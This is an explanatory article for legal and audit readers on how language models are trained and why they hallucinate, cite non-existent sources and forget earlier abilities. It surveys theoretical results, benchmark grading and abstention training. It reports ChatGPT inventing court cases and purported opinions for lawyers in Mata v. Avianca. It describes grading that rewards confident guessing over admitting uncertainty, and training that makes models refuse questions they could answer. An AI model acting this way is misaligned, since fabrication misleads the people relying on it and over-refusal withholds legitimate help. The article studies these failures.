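# Hallucination, fabricated citations and catastrophic forgetting in language models, and what they mean for legal and audit work

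## How language models are trained, and what the three failures are

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text and writes by repeatedly choosing one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and lawyers and auditors use them. The models have three weaknesses that matter a great deal in work that depends on checkable sources. They state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. They cite court decisions and papers that do not exist. They can also lose abilities when their developers train them further, which is called catastrophic forgetting. All three weaknesses stem from how the models are trained.

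### Predicting the next token

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-word prediction with the words "so long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model spreads its probabilities over a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are whole words, but the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy breaks into 27 tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a family of six open models, five of which choose among about 250,000 tokens at every step.

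To write a sentence, the program picks one token, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities for the longer text and picks again. After the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the token "Charles" is likely, because the training text contains many questions followed by answers. Once "Charles" is in place, "Darwin" is likely. The program never looks up who wrote the book. It will produce a name for an obscure book in the same way, and that name may be wrong.

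The model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Developers adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature. In an example from the textbook's chapter *Large Language Models*, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the word "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and makes unlikely words even less likely.

The probabilities come from a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the process of setting these weights. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion of them.

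### Loss and the gradient step

At the start of training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the predictions. Developers measure how bad a prediction was with a number called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the training text. If the next token in the example above is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53. The loss would be zero if the model had given the right token a probability of 1.

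The training software then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This is called a gradient step. Jurafsky and Martin compare the procedure to hiking down a canyon by always taking the steepest way downhill.

Their chapter *Logistic Regression* works through one training step by hand for a model with only three adjustable numbers. The model estimates the probability that a review is favourable. One number multiplies the count of positive words, another multiplies the count of negative words, and the third is a constant. The example review is favourable and contains three positive words and two negative ones. With all three numbers at zero, the model gives "favourable" a probability of 0.5. The gradient is −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5, so with a step size of 0.1 the numbers become 0.15, 0.10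 and 0.05. The probability for the same review rises to 0.67, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.40.

The step also raised the number attached to negative words, so a review with two negative words and no positive ones now gets 0.56 instead of 0.50. The model's prediction improved for the review used in the step but got worse for this other one. Later steps on unfavourable reviews would bring the number for negative words back down, but without them the damage stays. Catastrophic forgetting is the same effect in a network with billions of weights.

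### From pretraining to an assistant

Pretraining repeats the gradient step over an enormous collection of documents, and it gives a model most of its knowledge. The K2-Horizon team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. A good part of this data was machine-generated. In the next phase, which the team calls mid-training, it continued the same next-token task on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with much longer documents.

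What comes out of pretraining is a base model. It continues text well and follows instructions badly. When researchers asked an early GPT model to translate "The small dog" into French, it produced "The small dog crossed the road." (The term "base model" also has a looser use, for whatever model a developer starts from before the training under discussion.)

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In one method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or other models first write example answers to instructions. The developer then trains the model to predict those answers token by token, with the same loss as before. Fine-tuning is the general word for any further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as a law firm training a purchased model on its own contracts.

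In reinforcement learning, or RL, the model generates the answers itself. A program or a person scores them, and the update makes the better-scored answers more likely. Mathematics suits this well because software can check the result. A related method uses pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as preferable. Jurafsky and Martin give examples adapted from a public dataset. For the question "What is malaria?", the rejected answer is "I don't know what malaria is." Another question asks whether ketchup is a smoothie, and the answer preferred over a flat "Yes" falsely claims that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies. This kind of training pushes the model towards answers that the person marking the pairs preferred, and truth is only one part of that preference.

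The order of the stages varies. The textbook puts SFT first, then preference training, then RL. The K2-Horizon team put RL before SFT for its largest model. It used RL to train five separate copies, one each for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with abstention, which means giving an answer such as "I don't know" instead of guessing. It then merged the five copies' weights into one model and finished with SFT to fill the gaps it found. Each stage changes weights that earlier stages set.

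### How far has a model moved?

Researchers who study forgetting need to say how much a round of training has changed a model's answers. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities over the same possible answers:

KL(old‖new) = sum over all answers of old × log₂(old ÷ new)

Suppose a model gives the two possible answers to a question probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before fine-tuning, and 0.5 each afterwards. The first answer contributes 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or 0.76 bits, and the second contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or −0.23 bits. Their sum, 0.53 bits, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. If they had not changed, the sum would be zero.

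The order inside the brackets matters, since KL(new‖old) for the same pair is 0.74 bits. With the old model first, the measure weights each change by the old model's probability for that answer, so it rises steeply when training nearly eliminates an answer to which the old model gave a high probability. It doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement, as moving away from the 0.9 answer would be if that answer was wrong.

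KL divergence can also be used to limit how much a model's answers change during fine-tuning. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use a method they call self-distillation, which adds a KL(old‖new) term to the loss, with a frozen earlier copy of the model as "old". The loss then penalizes drift from the earlier answers as well as errors on the new examples. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any training in which a model learns to match itself, an earlier version of itself, or itself with a different input.

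### The three failures

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a theory paper largely from OpenAI, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each date looks like a correct answer, so a reader who asked only once would have no sign that it was wrong.

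A fabricated citation is a reference to a case, paper or other source that does not exist. It is a kind of hallucination that deserves its own name because citations are supposed to let readers check statements. The best-known example is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a decision that two New York lawyers cited in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. ChatGPT had made it up, along with at least five others. According to Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers responded to the first challenge by submitting purported copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had generated those too. Misrepresenting a source is a different fault, in which the case or paper is real but does not say what the writer cites it for, or does not contain the quoted words. A reader can detect a fabricated citation by looking up the name, but must read the source to detect a misrepresentation.

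Catastrophic forgetting is a marked loss of earlier abilities or knowledge caused by later training. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a general model on thousands of contract summaries. The model's summaries improve, but an employee later finds that it can no longer do percentage calculations it used to handle easily. The training changed the weights to suit the summaries, and the calculations depended on some of the same weights. Losing what a user said when a chat ends is different, because a conversation doesn't change the weights.

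Jurafsky and Martin warn that "forget", like "know" and "deceive", is shorthand when applied to a program. This matters when distinguishing hallucination from lying, which means saying something one believes to be false in order to mislead. The definition of hallucination doesn't require belief or intent, so some researchers prefer the term "confabulation", a clinical word for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive.

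*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulation" only for confident errors that persist however the question is reworded. If some rewording produces the right answer, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion". The term comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer "two", though they know that it was Noah who took them. So a model's error need not involve deceit, even if the model can answer correctly when the question is worded differently.

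Errors that a model copies from its training data are harder to separate from invented ones. If thousands of web pages repeat a misconception, a model trained on them may repeat it too, and the output is just as false as an invented birthday. But the copied error has a different cause and a different remedy, which is better data. Kalai and colleagues rule out copying in their main argument by assuming error-free training text, and they still derive errors in the model's output.

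A model is clearly right to invent a case name when a user asks for a short story about an imaginary lawsuit. If the same name appears in a court filing, it is a fabricated citation.

### What people count when they count hallucinations

The word "hallucination" has changed meaning more than once. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. It later came to mean false statements about the world in general.

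Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on whether the old or the new sense is used. Suppose a user supplies a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher could mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone testing general knowledge would mark it correct. Liu and colleagues want every test to state what it treats as the truth, how much of that the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. They argue that without this information, a claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has no clear meaning.

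Few papers meet that standard. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The others left room for counting openly uncertain answers as hallucinations too. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish the two, but four said their own work had done so. The confusion also affects detection tools. When Kim and colleagues retested published methods, these flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors, which readers are more likely to miss.

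Four definitions matter for law and audit work. The sources are the theory paper, the fine-tuning experiments, the court database and a test of factual recall by the company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test.

| Where the figure comes from | What counts as a hallucination | What the figure expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of pretraining (Kalai and colleagues) | Any plausible falsehood | Share of everything the model outputs |
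| Benchmark of factual recall (Jackson and colleagues) | A wrong answer given instead of a partly right one or an abstention | Wrong answers as a share of all answers that were not fully correct |
| Research on forgetting (Kaplan and colleagues) | A wrong answer to a question that the model got right before fine-tuning | Loss of accuracy on facts the model used to know |
| Court records (Charlotin) | Mainly fabricated, misquoted or misrepresented authorities in a filing | Number of decisions; no rate |

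Rates under these definitions cannot be compared. For example, if a fine-tuned model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and says "I don't know" to the other 30, its hallucination rate as a share of all outputs is 10%. The benchmark's formula divides the 10 wrong answers by the 40 questions the model did not answer correctly, which gives 25%. If the model answered 50 of the 100 questions correctly before fine-tuning and now answers four of those 50 wrongly, its rate under the forgetting researchers' definition is 8%. No percentage can be calculated for any model from the court database, because it does not count the filings in which the model's citations were sound.

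## Why learning from text produces false statements

A language model trained only on true sentences will still write false ones. Kalai and colleagues proved this for base models in 2025, and their proof gives a minimum error rate. Pretraining rewards a model for closely matching its training text, and that text is full of details no one could guess, such as birthdays. The model learns what such details look like and how often they come up. It then produces details of the same kind that it never saw in training.

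A model can avoid all false statements by always outputting "I don't know" or by only repeating sentences from an error-free training set, but either way it predicts new text badly. The proof therefore has to show that a model which predicts text well must make errors.

### Writing is at least as hard as judging

Plausible statements of a given kind, such as statements about people's birthdays, are either valid or errors. The valid ones form the set V, and the errors form the set E. The training text contains only valid statements. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to statements in E.

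Now imagine a test, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half of its statements come from the training text and half are random picks from E, and the test-taker has to say which are valid. A language model can take this test without further training. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, the statement counts as accepted. Otherwise it counts as rejected. The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv, and the theorem links it to the errors in the model's own writing:

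err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, so it is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text.

In the proof, a test-taker can make two kinds of mistake. One is to accept a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts a statement only if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|E|. The probability that the model writes a wrongly accepted statement is therefore at least twice that statement's share of the test.

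The other mistake is to reject a true statement. Suppose the rejected true statements make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. If δ is zero, statements below the threshold also make up 30% of the model's output. Each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true ones account for at most |V|/|E| of the total output. The rest of the 30% must be false.

The bound can be very close to a model's real error rate. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 and the model's real error rate is 364/365, both about 99.73%.

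If the model always answers "I don't know" instead, its error rate is zero. But δ is now 1, because the model puts all its probability on an answer that never occurs in this example's training text. The bound falls below zero, so any error rate satisfies it.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A model could avoid errors by letting δ grow, but pretraining tends to reduce it. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on statements above the threshold, but these make up only 60% of the training text. Scaling their probabilities down a little, and the others up, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the loss changes with this scaling at a rate of exactly δ, here 0.1. As long as δ isn't zero, a small adjustment would lower the loss, and gradient steps tend to make it if the model is flexible enough.

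The theorem needs agreement at only one threshold, which is a weaker requirement than full calibration. A weather forecaster is fully calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain, on 80% of the days she gives an 80% chance, and so on. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit the theory. The base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning. Post-training can reduce errors by giving up some calibration, so the bound limits base models far more than finished assistants.

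### Facts that appear once

The general bound is hard to use, because no one knows err_iiv for a real model. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues replace it with something that a developer could count:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this version the model answers questions. Each question c has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and "min" takes the smallest such number across all questions. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

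Suppose the singleton rate is 20% and all the questions are about birthdays, with 364 wrong dates each. The second term is 2/364, or 0.5%. With 100 million training examples, the third term is 1.5%, so the model must get at least 18% of its answers wrong, minus δ. With one million examples, the third term grows to 11.8% and the bound drops to about 8%. With 100,000, the third term exceeds 30%, so the bound is below zero and the theorem no longer implies any minimum error rate.

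The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorizes every answer in its training data. On all other questions, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most 20.1%.

This model correctly states every birthday it saw once, and all its errors concern people whose birthdays it never saw. The singletons matter only because they can be used to estimate how many such people there are. Alan Turing devised this kind of estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. For example, if a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5%.

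*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) connected the Good–Turing estimate to hallucination. One of its examples is a post about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If half of all such posts report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. The 2025 theorem extended this result to include questions and abstention.

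The 2025 theorem assumes that users' questions come in the same proportions as in the training data. Many of the questions are then about people whose birthdays come up often, such as Einstein, and models rarely get those wrong. A user who asks mainly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate than the theorem's minimum.

### Tests and objections

If the theory is right, hallucination should rise with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), using very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often facts were repeated. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. It stayed below the singleton rate, which the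 theory allows because the calibration error rose too.

They then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Lower singleton rates again led to fewer hallucinations. They also repeated some training examples to try to worsen calibration. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%. In GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition made hallucination worse, but early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

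These experiments support the direction of the effect but not its exact size. Miao and Kearns found that the numerical relationship varied so much between models that they tested only the overall pattern. Fine-tuning a small model on made-up biographies also differs greatly from pretraining a large one on the web. The review was not fully independent either, since the initials and employers of the two listed reviewers match those of Kalai and Vempala.

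Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to the 2023 paper's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for statements about lunches, but in science some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. The correct answers became available only after the models' knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons led to more correct proposals.

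When a model goes beyond its training data, it can produce both discoveries and errors. Uzunoglu and colleagues calculate that if each plausible candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model should produce one false candidate for every true one. That ratio may work well for a chemist who can test both, but it works badly for a lawyer who needs a case that exists.

Another objection is that the 2025 paper gives two reasons for hallucination without measuring their effects separately, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out. A model may lack the fact, or its training may have rewarded guessing.

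### Errors that have nothing to do with rare facts

Some errors occur because the model is badly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is 1, which anyone can work out without having seen it in a document. In ten trials, the model answered 2 or 3. Other assistants of early 2025 did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so it doesn't process the letters one by one. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right.

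The general bound covers such cases too, because a model that can't represent the difference between right and wrong answers will do badly on the Is-It-Valid test. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only the words "out of". It therefore makes the same predictions for both, although the first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

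The paper lists three more causes of false statements. Some questions require impossibly long computations, such as decrypting a message without the key. Some prompts differ from anything common in the training data. For example, a model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may give the answer to a more familiar question about feathers and lead. Real training data also contains errors that models repeat, so error rates may be higher than the theorem's minimum.

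Rare facts are also a poor explanation for invented citations. Kalai and Vempala note that most publications appear many times in training data because they are listed in other papers' references, on authors' web pages and in indexes. They conclude that there is no statistical need for a model to invent titles, and suggest that the model may have too little capacity to store all the real ones.

### Running out of memory

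Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, formalize and prove this suggestion. They remove the problem of unseen facts by counting every claim outside a known list as false. The model has seen the whole list in training and only has to remember it. Even so, if its memory is limited, the best strategy is to accept some false claims.

In their setting, the model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be on the list. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores for the n facts on the list, and μ_N the distribution for all other claims. When the facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible claims, the memory needed is about

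n · KL(μ_K‖μ_N) bits

Researchers also use this KL divergence to measure how much fine-tuning has changed a model. If facts and false claims get the same scores, the divergence is zero and the model needs no memory. The more the scores differ, the more the model has to store.

In the simplest case, the model accepts every fact and also accepts a fraction ε of the false claims. The divergence is log₂(1 ÷ ε). Accepting 1% of false claims requires 6.6 bits of memory per fact, and accepting 0.1% requires 10 bits. Each halving of the error rate adds one bit per fact, and an error rate of zero would require unlimited memory. Programmers have long accepted the same trade-off in Bloom filters, compact data structures that check whether an item is on a list and sometimes give a false positive.

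Guo and Li prove that when a model has too little memory and is trained with the ordinary logarithmic loss, the best solution gives all the facts one high score, most false claims a score of zero, and the remaining false claims exactly the same high score as the facts. Giving a false claim a middling score would add to the loss without saving any memory, because memory is saved only where false claims share a score with facts. A user therefore can't set a cut-off that removes those high-scoring false claims without removing the facts as well.

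Guo and Li checked this by training small networks to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks gave some false strings the same high scores as true ones. The measured divergence was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the errors the networks made. When Guo and Li put more weight on recognizing true strings, the networks accepted many more false ones.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small pretrained language model, on lists of 10,000 numbers. Some lists contained random 13-digit numbers and others real ISBNs, which identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic publisher prefixes, so the model couldn't reject them on appearance alone. In all twelve runs, the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum, and the model did no better on ISBNs than on random numbers.

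A low error rate can still mean a very large number of errors. There are 10 trillion possible 13-digit numbers, so a model that wrongly accepts 1% of them accepts about 100 billion false numbers alongside its 10,000 true ones. However, the experiments measured how models score claims they are given, not how often they write false claims unprompted.

Guo and Li argue that even a model with billions of weights uses little of its memory for isolated facts, because grammar and other general patterns reduce the training loss more and so take priority. Further training on particular facts can give those facts a larger share of the memory, and storing facts in a database outside the model avoids the limit.

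### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. They imagine a numbered list of models and a numbered list of questions, then define a world in which the right answer to each question differs from the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. In a variation of the argument, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

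The proof is sound, but it reveals little about the errors that users see. It constructs a set of right answers to defeat the models, and there is no reason to think that birthdays or court decisions resemble that set. The proof also counts any departure from the one correct output as a hallucination. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to models with access to outside knowledge.

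Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, add that a model can hallucinate on infinitely many questions and still do so extremely rarely. For example, a model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone asks questions that long. The researchers prove that with enough good training data and a suitable training method, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes. Their proof doesn't rely on any patterns in the answers, so the amount of data needed may be far more than anyone could collect.

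Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that in the framework of the 2023 paper, any model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone won't prevent this. The result depends on an unusual definition of truth, under which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

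The impossibility results rest on different assumptions, and each leaves a way out:

| Result | What it assumes | How a model can avoid errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues, singleton theorem | Error-free training text, answers without any pattern, a small δ | Abstain more often than the training text does |
| Das and Srivastava | True statements are rare, and all unseen ones are equally likely to be true | Say nothing that isn't in the training data |
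| Guo and Li | Facts without any pattern, far more false claims than facts, limited memory | Reject every claim, or look facts up elsewhere |
| Xu and colleagues | The right answers can follow any computable rule, and the model learns only from examples | Refuse all unseen questions, or use outside knowledge |

Other research examines what a program can learn from correct examples alone. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, build on a result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. In that setting, the program is given a collection of possible languages and sentences from one of them, and must produce new sentences in that language. If the possible languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some program will stop making errors after a finite number of them. Panigrahi and colleagues show that for some larger collections, a fixed rate of error is unavoidable,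 and for at least one collection, a program may never produce a correct sentence. Whether errors are inevitable therefore depends on how many languages are possible.

Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the idea that hallucination is unavoidable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could use them where they apply and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would be much less useful than a chatbot. In a talk on their work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. He blamed its persistence on tests that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so that a model does better by guessing.

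## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose a test asks for 3,650 birthdays that a model has never seen. A model that picks a date at random each time will get about ten right, while one that always says "I don't know" will get none right. The guessing model ranks higher on accuracy, although nearly all its answers are false.

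Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their theory paper, that this kind of grading is a large part of why hallucination survives post-training.

### Why abstaining never pays

Observation 1 in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is that abstaining is never the best choice on a test with binary grading, where every response earns 1 or 0 and an abstention always earns 0. This holds whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

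When wrong answers and abstentions both earn zero points, some guess always scores better on average than abstaining. The test-taker may not know which response is right, but knows that at least one is. The number of possible responses is finite, and their probabilities of being right add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a probability above zero. That response earns more than zero points on average, even if its chance of being right is one in a million.

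The argument does not depend on how the model works. It applies equally to a model that can search the web, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

Kalai and colleagues checked how common binary grading is among ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They took the benchmarks from four public leaderboards in June 2025. Nine of the ten use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH and Omni-MATH) and a broad set of expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam). On SWE-bench, where models must fix faults in real software, a statement of uncertainty scores the same as a fix that doesn't work.

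The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real user chats on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair one with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer, and it doesn't get full credit on any of the ten benchmarks.

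Other tests do reward abstention. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene of a bombing, and the model is asked who planted the bomb. The right answer is that no one can tell. But tests like this rarely appear on the most prominent leaderboards.

### Putting a price on mistakes

Some exams, including several Indian entrance exams and formerly the American SAT, deduct points for wrong answers to discourage blind guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring language models the same way and stating the rule in each question. The question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, such as 0.75. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

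If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is zero when p equals t and positive when p is larger, so answering pays only above the target. For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the choice changes as the target rises:

| Confidence target t | Penalty for a mistake | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
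| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

In the third row, the model gains 0.6 × 1 and loses 0.4 × 3. (The first version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

Penalizing errors is an old idea, and many hallucination tests already do it without stating the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the penalty and add it to the main benchmarks instead of creating more specialized ones. The right penalty depends on the use, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift. When the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often scores best if the penalty is low, and a model that abstains often scores best if it is high. With a stated penalty, a single model can score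 best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. The 2025 paper calls this behavioral calibration, and testers can check it by asking the same questions with different stated penalties.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring rule affects whether a safeguard against hallucination looks worthwhile. They ran four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With the safeguard, a model answers each question twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

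For Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of all questions. It also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. It helped even when wrong answers carried no penalty, because the models then used the check to choose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

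Scoring can also change which of two models looks better. Without a stated rule on guessing, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, so it had higher accuracy but nearly four times as many errors. When both models were told always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini could answer at least as many questions correctly as o4-mini, so its lower accuracy in the first run came from abstaining more often.

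### What post-training does to calibration

Pretraining rewards a model for assigning probabilities that match its training text. If the text suggests that the answer to a question is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, the model scores best by giving A and B those probabilities.

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward instead pushes the model towards giving the more likely answer every time. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time. If the model answers A with probability q and B otherwise, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when q is 1. After training, the model is still right only 60% of the time, but it gives its answer a probability near 1. A similar effect could explain why GPT-4 became less well calibrated during reinforcement learning. The effect also removes a useful warning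 sign, because a user who repeats the question no longer sees the answer change.

A loss of calibration can be harmless. For example, a model becomes less calibrated when it learns to abstain on birthdays that were not in its training data.

Developers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. Humanity's Last Exam does this and reports the calibration error, which measures how far the stated confidence is from the actual share of right answers. In mid-2025 this error was above 70% for most models. Kalai and colleagues warn against treating calibration error as a measure of hallucination, because a model that always states 0% confidence has an error of zero if it gets every question wrong and 100% if it gets every question right.

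### Training models to abstain

The most direct remedy is to include the penalty for wrong answers in training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Under this reward, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). A λ of 3 gives the same 75% target as before. The paper suggests a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which would require about 99% confidence. A λ of 0 is ordinary training, in which the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right.

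Rewards with three levels reduce wrong answers. *TIAR* (2026) cites earlier work by Wei and colleagues in which such rewards cut hallucination by 19.1%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different rewards for abstaining on several models and datasets. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

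A model can learn to refuse too much. *KARL* (2026) traces this to a common training method in which the model answers each question several times and the update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. If a model tries a hard question eight times and gives seven wrong answers at −1 each and one abstention at 0, the average is −0.875, so the update makes abstention more likely. The same happens whenever the attempts include errors and abstentions but no correct answer, which is common early in training. Once all eight attempts are abstentions, they score the same, so the update makes none of them more or less likely. The model then keeps refusing, even if it could have learned the answer.

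*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) deals with this problem in search agents, models that look for information before answering. The researchers first measure how often the model answers each training question correctly when it isn't allowed to abstain. They then set a lower reward for abstaining on questions it usually gets right. During training, a correction lowers this reward further if the model abstains too often and raises it if the model abstains too rarely. In extreme cases, abstaining earns −1, as if it were a mistake.

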